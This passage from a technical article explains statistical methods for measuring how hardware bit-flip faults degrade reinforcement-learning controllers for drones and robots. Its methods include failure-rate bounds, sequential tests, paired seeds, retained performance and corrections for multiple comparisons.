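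Another option is an interval that works for any returns between 0 and a known maximum R. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives

m ± R × √(ln 40 / (2n))

at 95% confidence. With R = 500 and 30 flights, the margin is ±124. This is safe for D, but for A it is about 13 times as wide as the t interval.

### The standard deviation

Engineers seldom publish an interval for the standard deviation, although a few dozen episodes estimate it rather poorly. If the returns are normal, the true value σ lies, with 95% confidence, in the range

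s × √((n − 1)/χ²_high) to s × √((n − 1)/χ²_low)

where χ²_high and χ²_low are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 30 episodes they are 45.7 and 16.0. The table gives the resulting range as a multiple of the measured standard deviation.

| Episodes | Lowest plausible value | Highest plausible value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
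| 100 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 1.05 |

If 30 flights by A have a standard deviation of 25, the true value could be anywhere from 20 to 34. With 30 flights each, an engineer can tell two controllers apart by their spread only if one standard deviation is at least about 1.45 times the other.

Heavy tails widen these ranges, because a few extreme returns then determine most of the result. Statisticians measure the weight of the tails by the kurtosis κ, the average fourth power of the deviations divided by σ⁴. In a reasonably large sample, the relative standard error of s is roughly

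½ × √((κ − 1)/n)

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which gives 13% for 30 episodes. A kurtosis of 9 doubles this to 26%, and the plausible range widens to very roughly 0.6 to 1.7 times the estimate. The engineer would need four times as many episodes to get back to 13%.

B has a kurtosis of only 3.25, because its crashes are frequent. D's kurtosis is 63, and 30 flights are too few to estimate its spread usefully. Its true standard deviation is 50, but the estimate is zero in the 63% of tests without a crash, 74 in the 29% with one crash, and above 100 in the rest. The chi-square range never contains the true value, because it is zero when there are no crashes and starts at 59 or higher when there are any.

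### The failure rate

Suppose a controller has a failure rate p. The probability that it gets through n independent episodes without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect test, the engineer sets this probability to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a controller completes 30 test episodes without failing, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 9.5%. For larger tests of n episodes, the bound is about 3/n. The same reasoning applies to a controller that never succeeds. The robot-arm model that failed in all 50 attempts after three bit flips could still have a success rate of up to 5.8%.

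| Episodes without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Chance of missing a 5% failure rate | Chance of missing a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% | 74% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | below 0.01% | 5% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

A controller that crashes in one flight out of 20 has about a one in five chance of completing 30 test flights without a crash. An engineer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash needs 59 flights.

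When failures occur, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method sets the upper bound at the failure rate for which that many failures or fewer would have only a 5% probability. For 30 episodes, the bound is 14.9% after one failure, 19.5% after two and 23.9% after three.

Many researchers instead use the normal approximation, the formula used earlier to calculate margins for success rates. It is convenient for planning a large test, but after 30 flights without a failure it gives a margin of zero.

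Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked this approximation on small sets of test questions for language models. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals computed with the bootstrap also did poorly.

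Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, and they consider the exact interval too wide. Their simulation gives every success rate equal weight, whereas a safety engineer mostly cares about failure rates near zero. At those rates, a 95% Wilson interval can miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. With 30 episodes and a true failure rate of 0.58%, it misses 16% of the time, because a single failure lifts the lower limit to 0.59%. These errors overstate the danger, so they matter less in a safety test. After 30 episodes without a failure, the upper limit of the two-sided interval is 11.4% by Wilson's method and 11.6% by the exact one, and either is far better than reporting a margin of zero.

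In robotics, *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) revives a little-used bound, calculated after adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. The random number fills the gaps between whole numbers of successes, so the bound has exactly the stated confidence level and is on average as tight as possible.

The drawback is that two laboratories with identical results can publish different bounds. After 30 successes in 30 episodes, a random draw of 0 gives the usual upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate, and a draw of 0.5 gives 7.4%. A draw above 0.95 gives a limit of zero, which is unsuitable for a safety document. Someone could also repeat the draw until it gave a low limit.

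### The worst episodes

The worst 5% of 30 episodes is one and a half episodes. To calculate their average return, or CVaR, the engineer counts the lowest return fully and the second lowest by half:

(x₁ + 0.5 × x₂) / 1.5

Controller D's true worst-5% average is about 281, but a 30-flight test never gives an estimate close to that. It gives 406 with no crashes, 135 with one and zero with more. Even for well-behaved returns, the estimate tends to be slightly too high, by about 4 points on average for controller A, because 30 flights seldom include returns from far into the tail.

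A bootstrap interval would not reveal how uncertain this is, since no resample can contain a return lower than the lowest one in the test. Vincent and colleagues take a different approach and put a bound on the whole distribution of returns. The standard version is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With 95% confidence, for every threshold at once, the true share of returns at or below the threshold exceeds the measured share by no more than

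√(ln 20 / (2n)) ≈ 1.22/√n

They use a slightly tighter version of this bound. An engineer can derive limits for the average, any percentile or the CVaR from such a bound without assuming anything about the distribution's shape.

With 30 flights, the bound is about 22 percentage points. Even if every flight went well, up to 22% of future flights could have the lowest possible return, and the average over the worst 5% could equal that minimum. The bound begins to limit how bad the worst 10% can be only after about 150 episodes, and the worst 5% after about 600. The exact binomial limit of 9.5% is much tighter, but valid only for one threshold that the engineer chose in advance.

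A weaker statement about the tail needs fewer flights. Among 59 independent returns, there is a 95% probability that at least one falls within the worst 5% of the distribution. The lowest of the 59 is therefore a lower bound for the 5th percentile with 95% confidence. It does not bound the worst-5% average, which also depends on how low the returns below that percentile are. D's 5th percentile is 406, a good return, but its worst-5% average is 281.

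### A hundred training runs per algorithm

In an influential 2021 study, Agarwal and colleagues used much larger samples than are usual in robotics, but they sampled training runs instead of episodes. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari video games. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs on these games. They then repeatedly drew smaller samples from their 100 runs to see how much the median score depended on luck.

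The medians became reliable only with 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many in the field believed were enough. The researchers also compared one algorithm with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised artificially. Using the median, they needed 25 runs to establish an improvement of 25% and 100 runs to establish one of 10%.

They also drew 10,000 small samples from 200 runs of one algorithm to check bootstrap intervals. Nominal 95% intervals worked well from about 10 runs but were too narrow with three. When three returns from one task are bootstrapped, the lowest return fills all three places in one of every 27 possible resamples, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest return to the highest. If returns are symmetric around their true average, all three will fall on the same side of it in a quarter of tests,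 so the interval will contain the true average only 75% of the time.

These run counts do not translate directly into numbers of episodes. Each run in the Atari study trains a new network, and its score on a game is already an average over 100 test episodes. Ten runs on 26 games also give the bootstrap 260 scores, while ten flights give it only ten returns. The result for ten runs therefore does not justify trusting a bootstrap of ten flights.

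### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An engineer with a physical robot may not be able to run hundreds of episodes, but can avoid running more than a comparison needs. However, repeating an ordinary significance test as results come in, and continuing only if they are unclear, raises the chance of a false positive. If two controllers are equally good and the engineer tests for a difference at the 5% level after every tenth episode, up to 100, one of them will appear better at some point in about 19% of cases.

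Sequential tests allow repeated checks without this problem. In STEP, a method by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, the engineer fixes an error rate and a maximum number of trials in advance. After each trial of both controllers, the engineer applies a precalculated rule to the two success counts to decide whether to declare a winner or run another trial. The rule spreads the permitted error evenly across the trials, so with a 5% error rate and a maximum of 50 trials, each trial can contribute up to 0.1 percentage points.

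The researchers applied STEP to results from a towel-folding robot. An early version of its network had succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each version, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. The 50 trials used only five start arrangements, ten times each, so the result may not hold for other arrangements.

Smaller differences take far more trials to detect. A robot that put a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% of 100 trials when other objects were less often in the way and in 59% when they were more often in the way. Using STEP, the researchers could not tell whether the difference was real, and they estimate that they would have needed to allow for up to 500 trials in each condition. Likewise, an engineer who injects errors and sees success fall from 68% to 59% over 100 trials each cannot be confident that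 the errors caused the drop.

STEP works only with successes and failures. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to returns and partial credit with a method called N-SCORE. The engineer rescales every return to lie between 0 and 1, starts with an evidence score of X = 1, and updates it after each pair of episodes:

X_new = X_old × (1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀))

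Here r₁ and r₀ are the rescaled returns of the new and old controllers, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method adjusts using only earlier episodes. If the new controller is no better, X does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So the engineer can stop as soon as X reaches 20 and keep the error rate at or below 5%.

In an invented example, a hardened controller that always returns 490 is compared with controller B, and ξ stays at 1. When both fly well, their returns are equal and X does not change. When B crashes, the rescaled returns are 0.98 and 0.08, so X grows by a factor of 1.9. After five crashes, X is 24.8 and the test ends. B crashes in a fifth of its flights, so the test takes 25 flights of each controller on average.

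Partial credit can make many trials unnecessary because it distinguishes a robot that nearly finishes from one that never moves. Over five simulated tasks, N-SCORE with partial credit needed 598 episodes out of a maximum of 2,000, while STEP with only success or failure needed 1,280. On physical robots, they needed 286 and 376 out of a maximum of 500. With continuous returns, N-SCORE distinguished two reinforcement-learning controllers after 8 episodes each on one simulated robot, but needed 267 each on a pole-balancing task where their performance was similar and highly variable.

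An engineer who wants to rank five protection methods must compare ten pairs, and dividing a 5% error rate equally leaves only 0.5% for each. Badithela and colleagues start with N-SCORE and, once a pair has a winner, pass its share of the error rate on to the undecided pairs. Their procedure can also use simulation results to decide which pairs get larger shares at the start. If the simulator is wrong, the test may take longer, but its error rate remains valid. The procedure needed up to 50% fewer robot trials than other rigorous methods.

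Sequential tests are designed to find which controller is better, not to measure how good each one is. A test that stops after 20 trials leaves both success rates very uncertain, and it tends to exaggerate the difference because it stops when the results look clear. Vincent and colleagues therefore require engineers who use their bounds to choose the number of episodes before the test. Stopping early also saves less when the event of interest is rare. In one simulated task, STEP needed 225 trials of each controller to distinguish a 3% success rate from zero, and distinguishing a 3% crash rate from zero would be just as hard.

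### Episodes needed for each purpose

The table uses 95% confidence throughout.

| Purpose | Independent episodes |
|---|---|
| Average return to within half a standard deviation, normal returns | 18 |
| Average return to within a fifth of a standard deviation | about 100 |
| Average return to within a tenth of a standard deviation | about 390 |
| Standard deviation to within roughly 20%, normal returns | about 50 |
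| Standard deviation to within roughly 10%, normal returns | about 200 |
| Standard deviation to within roughly 10%, kurtosis of 9 | about 800 |
| Failure rate below 10%, if no failure occurs | 29 |
| Failure rate below 5%, if no failure occurs | 59 |
| Failure rate below 1%, if no failure occurs | 299 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, if no failure occurs | 2,995 |
| Failure rate near 5%, to within 2 percentage points | about 460 |
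| Ten episodes in the worst 5% | 200 |
| Bound of 5 percentage points on the whole distribution | about 600 |
| Telling success rates of 56% and 92% apart with STEP | about 20 per controller |
| Telling success rates of 59% and 68% apart with STEP | up to 500 per controller |

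## Expressing the loss and comparing controllers

An engineer who has flown enough episodes with and without faults must then use the two average returns to calculate how much the faults degraded performance. The same flights can give a loss of 50% with one formula and 29% with another. The engineer must also check whether chance alone could explain the difference between the averages.

### Drops, percentages and retained performance

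The absolute drop is the fault-free average reward minus the average under faults. It has the same units as the reward, so it works well within one task, but a 90-point drop in a drone task may not be comparable to a 90-point drop in a driving task. Dividing the drop by the fault-free average gives a percentage, but this percentage depends on the reward's zero point, as the coefficient of variation does, so it may not be comparable between tasks either.

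In an invented task, faults reduce the average return from −150 to −300, a loss of 100% if the minus signs are ignored. If the designer adds 500 points to every return, the average falls from 350 to 200, and the same 150-point drop is a loss of 43%.

Retained performance avoids this problem by measuring both averages from a reference point, usually the score of a policy that picks actions at random:

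retained performance = (m_f − m_r) / (m₀ − m_r)

Here m_f is the average under faults, m₀ is the fault-free average, and m_r is the random policy's average. A constant added to every return cancels out. In the table, the random policy scores −450 before the change.

| Rewards | Fault-free | Under faults | Absolute drop | Percentage drop | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −150 | −300 | 150 | 100% | 50% |
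| With 500 added | 350 | 200 | 150 | 43% | 50% |

Chan and colleagues scale video-game scores with the same formula, using a random policy as the lower reference and, for example, a human player as the upper one. In a fault test, the upper reference is the fault-free controller.

The reference point matters even when all the controllers' averages are positive. A controller whose average reward falls from 250 to 125 retains 50% of its performance if the engineer measures from zero. If the engineer measures from the score of a random policy, say −180, the controller retains (125 + 180) / (250 + 180), or 71%.

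Even the absolute drop depends on the test conditions. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares time limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps for the car that must rock out of a valley. Shorter limits made the average look better and hid much of the variation, because a stuck car stopped losing points sooner. Suppose the car loses one point per step, an intact controller escapes in 120 steps and a damaged one never does. The drop is 80 points with the shortest limit and 9,880 with the longest. If the random policy never escapes either, retained performance is zero with either limit.

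A damaged controller can also do worse than random, for instance by repeating one harmful action. In the example with a random score of −180, an average of −250 gives a retained performance of −16%. The engineer should not round this up to zero, because that would hide that the controller did worse than random.

Success rates have a natural zero, but a change in them can still be expressed in several ways. A fall from 80% to 60% is a drop of 20 percentage points, a relative loss of 25% and a doubling of the failure rate. Stating both success rates lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

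### A curve over bit error rates

Results at a single error rate may not be representative. The next table shows two more invented controllers, F and G, in a task where a random policy scores about zero. Retained performance is in brackets.

| Bit error rate | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 (100%) | 440 (100%) |
| 0.01% | 470 (98%) | 435 (99%) |
| 0.1% | 400 (83%) | 420 (95%) |
| 1% | 100 (21%) | 300 (68%) |

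Controller G retains a larger share of its fault-free performance than F at every error rate, but F is the better choice at 0.01% because it performs better without faults. Readers would not see this advantage if a report gave only retained performance or only results at 1%.

Reducing the curve to one number requires deciding which error rates matter. On a linear axis from 0 to 1%, the area under the curve depends mostly on the range from 0.1% to 1%, which makes up 90% of the width. That weighting is wrong if the machine will rarely operate in that range. An alternative is to report the highest tested error rate at which the controller retains, say, 95% of its performance. In *BERRY*, that rate is 0.01% for the ordinary drone controller and 0.1% for the hardened one, so hardening raised the tolerable error rate roughly tenfold.

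A smooth curve can still be imprecise. If the engineer keeps the same random draws while raising the error rate, as Stutz and colleagues do, neighbouring points share many of the same bit errors, so an unlucky set of draws can lower the whole curve without making it ragged.

### The baseline's own error

The fault-free average is also an estimate from a limited number of episodes, and so is the random policy's score. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, describes how to calculate confidence limits when both halves of a ratio are uncertain. For retained performance R with three independent averages, the usual approximation is

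SE(R) ≈ √(SE_f² + R² × SE₀² + (1 − R)² × SE_r²) / (m₀ − m_r)

If the averages of 125, 250 and −180 each come from 30 episodes with a standard deviation of 100, each has a standard error of 18.3. The full formula then gives R a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. Treating the baseline and the random score as exact would reduce this to 4.2.

The engineer can reduce the extra error with little effort by running more fault-free episodes. This is especially worthwhile for a curve of loss against error rate, because every point uses the same baseline. If the baseline is too high, the loss looks too large at every error rate.

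The approximation fails when the denominator is close to zero. Fieller's method, which Franz explains, still works there. Its confidence set contains every ratio ρ for which m_f − ρm₀ is not significantly different from zero. Suppose a task with positive and negative rewards has a fault-free average of 20 and an average under faults of 10, each with a standard error of 15. The method then excludes no ratio, because the true baseline could be zero. Franz points out that any method that always gives finite limits can miss its stated confidence level badly in such cases. The engineer should report the drop in points instead, or choose a reference point further from the baseline.

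### The same start states and seeds

Results vary between flights even without faults, because some flights start in an easy place and others in a cluttered corner. In a paired test, the engineer flies the intact and damaged networks from the same start state, with the same random seed for wind and other chance events, and analyses the difference within each pair.

If the two conditions have standard deviations σ₀ and σ_f and their returns have a correlation of ρ, the average difference over n pairs has a standard error of

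√((σ₀² + σ_f² − 2ρσ₀σ_f) / n)

If each condition has a standard deviation of 40 and 30 unpaired flights, the standard error of the difference in means is √(3,200/30), or about 10.3. With 30 pairs and a correlation of 0.8, it is √(640/30), or about 4.6. Unpaired testing would need 150 flights in each condition to match that. A measured drop of 15 points would be easy to attribute to chance in the unpaired test (p = 0.15) but not in the paired one (p = 0.003).

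Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between paired runs of an economic simulator in which a learned government policy either could or could not pay a universal basic income. Across 44 runs, the estimated change in an index of wealth inequality was −0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, without it. The simulator had no hardware faults, and each seed also controlled the policy's training, so these correlations may be higher than in a test of one damaged network. Pairing gains nothing if the correlation is zero and makes the estimate worse if it is negative.

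Using the same seed does not guarantee the same start state. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two networks of different sizes whose initial weights come from the same random-number generator as the environment's start position. The larger network needs more random numbers, so the environment starts in a different position. Fault injection can cause the same problem if it shares the environment's generator. For example, drawing one number per stored bit would use almost nine million numbers for the drone network in *BERRY*. The engineer should therefore give the fault injector its own generator.

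The benefit shrinks once a fault sends the machine down a different path. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) explain one reason, using models of disease, in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. As soon as one simulation draws a random number that the other does not, every later number can be used for a different purpose. A damaged drone that meets an extra obstacle might use a number for sensor noise that the intact drone uses for a gust of wind. Klein and colleagues keep the draws matched by giving each kind of random decision its own stream of numbers and tying the stream to the time step. For some of their applications, this cut the number of simulations needed more than tenfold.

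Matched draws help less once the two drones are in different places, however, because the same gust may push one away from a wall and the other into it. This lowers the correlation between their rewards. In the example above, the standard error is 7.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and 9.2 at 0.2, which is hardly better than no pairing. Pairing therefore helps most with mild faults, whose effects are the hardest to detect. Severe faults usually cause a drop large enough to detect without pairing.

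The engineer can also pair successes and failures by start state. Suppose 27 of 30 flights succeed with the intact network and 21 of 30 with the damaged one. An exact test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.10. If the damaged network failed from six start states where the intact one succeeded, and the reverse never happened, McNemar's paired test gives 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03.

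### Testing for a difference in averages

For unpaired returns, Welch's t-test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Welch's t-test suits fault tests because it does not assume equal standard deviations, and faults often change the spread. A paired t-test divides the average difference within pairs by its standard error. If several pairs share a fault map, the engineer should first average their differences so that each map counts once.

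A permutation test uses random shuffling instead of the formula. If faults made no difference, the labels "intact" and "damaged" would be arbitrary, so the engineer pools the returns, reassigns the labels at random thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one. With paired flights, the engineer instead swaps the labels within randomly chosen pairs.

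In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five training runs of the same learning algorithm on a simulated running robot. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031 and a bootstrap interval excluded zero, so both falsely indicated a difference. A test at the 5% level should make this mistake 5% of the time. When they repeatedly split runs of one algorithm into groups of five, the bootstrap made it about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%.

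They also worked through a power calculation, which estimates the chance of detecting a real difference. Two versions of an algorithm had averages of 3,523 and 4,905 over five runs each, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size with five runs each, and a 19% chance with ten. When they collected ten runs of each, the p-value was 0.0037. They warn that small pilot studies tend to underestimate the standard deviation, and therefore the number of runs needed, and recommend at least 20 runs in a pilot.

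Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six statistical tests on simulated and real results. They preferred Welch's test and advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 results per group or the permutation test with fewer than 10. When results were normally distributed, Welch's test detected a true difference of half a standard deviation in 48% of cases with 30 results per group and 94% with 100. It detected a difference of one standard deviation in 86% of cases with 20 results per group. Their samples are training runs, but the same calculation applies to independent test episodes.

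They also found that rank-based tests can give many false positives when two distributions have different shapes, and that a larger sample can make this worse. Controllers A and B, for example, both average 400 under faults, but B's return is higher in about 80% of random pairs of flights because B usually flies perfectly and only sometimes crashes. With 30 flights each, the Mann–Whitney rank test would rank B above A in about 97% of tests. That result would be correct for the typical flight but misleading about the average, and it would favour the controller that crashes.

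### Testing for a difference in spread

The classical F test compares the spread of two controllers' returns by dividing one variance by the other. If returns are normally distributed and one controller's standard deviation is 1.5 times the other's, the test detects the difference only a little under 60% of the time with 30 episodes per controller. Raising this to 80% takes about 50 episodes per controller.

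The F test's accuracy depends heavily on the data being normally distributed. In large samples with a kurtosis of 9, two equally variable controllers would appear to differ in variability about a third of the time instead of the intended 5%. According to *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances* (2010), the statistician George Box noted in 1953 that Bartlett's related test was more useful for checking normality than for comparing variances.

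The Brown–Forsythe test is more robust than the F test. It replaces each return with its distance from its own group's median, then compares the groups' average distances. *Subgroup Inconsistency and the Dilution Effect in Levene's Test for Homoscedasticity* (2026) describes the F test as slightly more powerful when the data are normal and the Brown–Forsythe test as better at controlling false positives when they are not.

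The Brown–Forsythe test's robustness makes it less able to detect differences in spread that come from rare crashes. B's standard deviation under faults is seven times A's, yet with 30 flights each, the test would detect a difference only a little over half the time. Most of B's flights lie exactly on its median, so their average distance from the median depends on a handful of crashes and is very uncertain. The test also compares these average distances rather than standard deviations. C and D both have a standard deviation of 50, but their average distances from the median are 50 and about 6.

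Neither test is designed for paired flights. For those, the engineer can calculate the sum and difference of the two returns in each pair and test whether the sums and differences are correlated, because their covariance equals the difference between the variances of the two returns. The ordinary correlation test can be unreliable when returns are not normal. In *The robusTest package*, Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues (2022) simulated two quantities that were uncorrelated but not independent. The ordinary test gave a false positive about 37% of the time, while their corrected version stayed near 5%.

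The engineer can also bootstrap the ratio of the two standard deviations, again redrawing whole fault maps and keeping any paired flights together. This gives a confidence interval for the ratio rather than only a p-value, but the ratio is undefined whenever a resample of the baseline has no variation.

Chan and colleagues built a permutation procedure for measures such as the interquartile range and CVaR. For each task, they calculate the measure for every algorithm and rank the algorithms. They average each algorithm's ranks over tasks and take the difference between two algorithms' averages. To see how unusual that difference is, they shuffle the runs between the two algorithms within each task, recalculate the measures and ranks, and repeat this 10,000 times.

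An engineer can adapt this by shuffling whole fault maps between two controllers, but this assumes that the controllers behave identically in every respect, including their averages. If one averages 490 and the other 300, each shuffled group mixes results from both, so its spread is much larger than either controller's. To test spread alone, the engineer should first subtract each controller's average from its results.

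### Many comparisons

Testing an average, a standard deviation, a failure rate and a CVaR at five bit error rates takes 20 tests. If faults changed nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so with 20 tests and a rate of 0.05, each p-value must be below 0.0025. Holm's method gives the same protection with less loss of power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

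Chan and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which limits the expected share of false findings among all the findings. For m tests, the kth smallest p-value must be no greater than

0.05 × k / (m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m))

and the engineer accepts every result up to the largest k that passes. With 20 tests, a lone finding needs a p-value below 0.0007, which is stricter than Bonferroni. If at least four tests give small p-values, the limit becomes more lenient than Bonferroni's. The method suits a broad search for effects, whereas a safety claim that must not contain even one false finding calls for Holm's. All three methods remain valid when the tests share fault maps.

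Running fewer tests is simpler than correcting for multiple comparisons. An engineer who chooses one measure and one error rate in advance doesn't need to correct that comparison and can present the others as exploratory.

### Choosing a checkpoint or fault rate afterwards

During training, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and often keep the one with the best score. Because the scores are noisy, the best one tends to overstate that checkpoint's true performance. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each has 30 test episodes with a standard deviation of 40. The highest of the 20 averages will typically be about 14 points above the true value.

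In a fault test, this bias can make harmless faults look damaging. If the engineer uses the winning score as the baseline and then runs new episodes under such faults, performance will seem to fall by 14 points. If the engineer instead picks the hardened checkpoint that scored best under faults and reports that score, hardening will look more effective than it is.

Agarwal and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in published results. The algorithm CURL had a higher reported median score than an older one, DER, but CURL's researchers had used a scoring method that involved taking a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its score was far above CURL's published result.

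The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one set of episodes and measure it with another. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* objects that this discards data and ignores the possibility that the first stage picked the wrong candidate. These objections matter for a claim about the best a training method can achieve, but much less for a controller that a manufacturer is about to install, since only the chosen checkpoint will be used in flight.

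Both controllers in a comparison also need the same number of training runs and the same amount of tuning. If an engineer trains 20 versions of a hardened controller and compares the best with a single ordinary one, the hardened controller has an advantage before any fault occurs. The same paper shows that a new learning algorithm can look far better than a standard one that still uses settings from another task, and it shows how much the standard one improves after retuning.

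Choosing the fault rate after seeing the results causes a similar bias. With eight fault rates to choose from, chance will often have widened the gap between controllers at one of them. Researchers can avoid this by publishing the results at every rate, or by taking the rate from measurements of the intended chip at its intended voltage.

### Significance tests or intervals

Researchers disagree about whether to test for statistical significance. Colas and colleagues (2019) call consistent checks of significance the first mandatory step towards reproducible science. Agarwal and colleagues advise against such tests and recommend reporting confidence intervals and effect sizes (how large the difference is). They object that the tests divide results into significant and not significant, and that people often misread a non-significant result as showing no effect and a significant one as important.

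Statistical significance is easy to misread in two ways when testing faults. Suppose 30 paired flights give an average drop of 6 points with a standard error of 4.6. The drop is not significant, but the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 15. With 3,000 pairs, a drop of just 1 point would be significant, although no operator would notice it.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* uses the language of significance but suggests that an interval on the difference may be preferable, because it also shows the size of the effect. It adds that a p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance of being wrong, and cites simulations in which the real error rate may be as high as 26%.

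Intervals are more useful than significance tests for measuring the effect of faults. Thousands of wrong bits almost certainly change a controller's average return at least slightly, so the engineer learns little from rejecting "no difference at all". An interval can also support a claim that faults do no meaningful harm, which a non-significant test result cannot. The engineer sets a tolerable loss in advance, say 10 points, and makes the claim only if the whole interval lies within that limit. In the example with 30 pairs, a loss of 15 points is still plausible, so the engineer could not make the claim.

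The effect size should be expressed in points or as retained performance. A common alternative, Cohen's d, divides the drop by the pooled standard deviation, which faults can inflate. Controllers A and B both lose 90 points, but if fault-free returns hardly vary, d is about 5.1 for A and about 0.7 for B. B appears far less degraded only because its crashes make its returns more variable.
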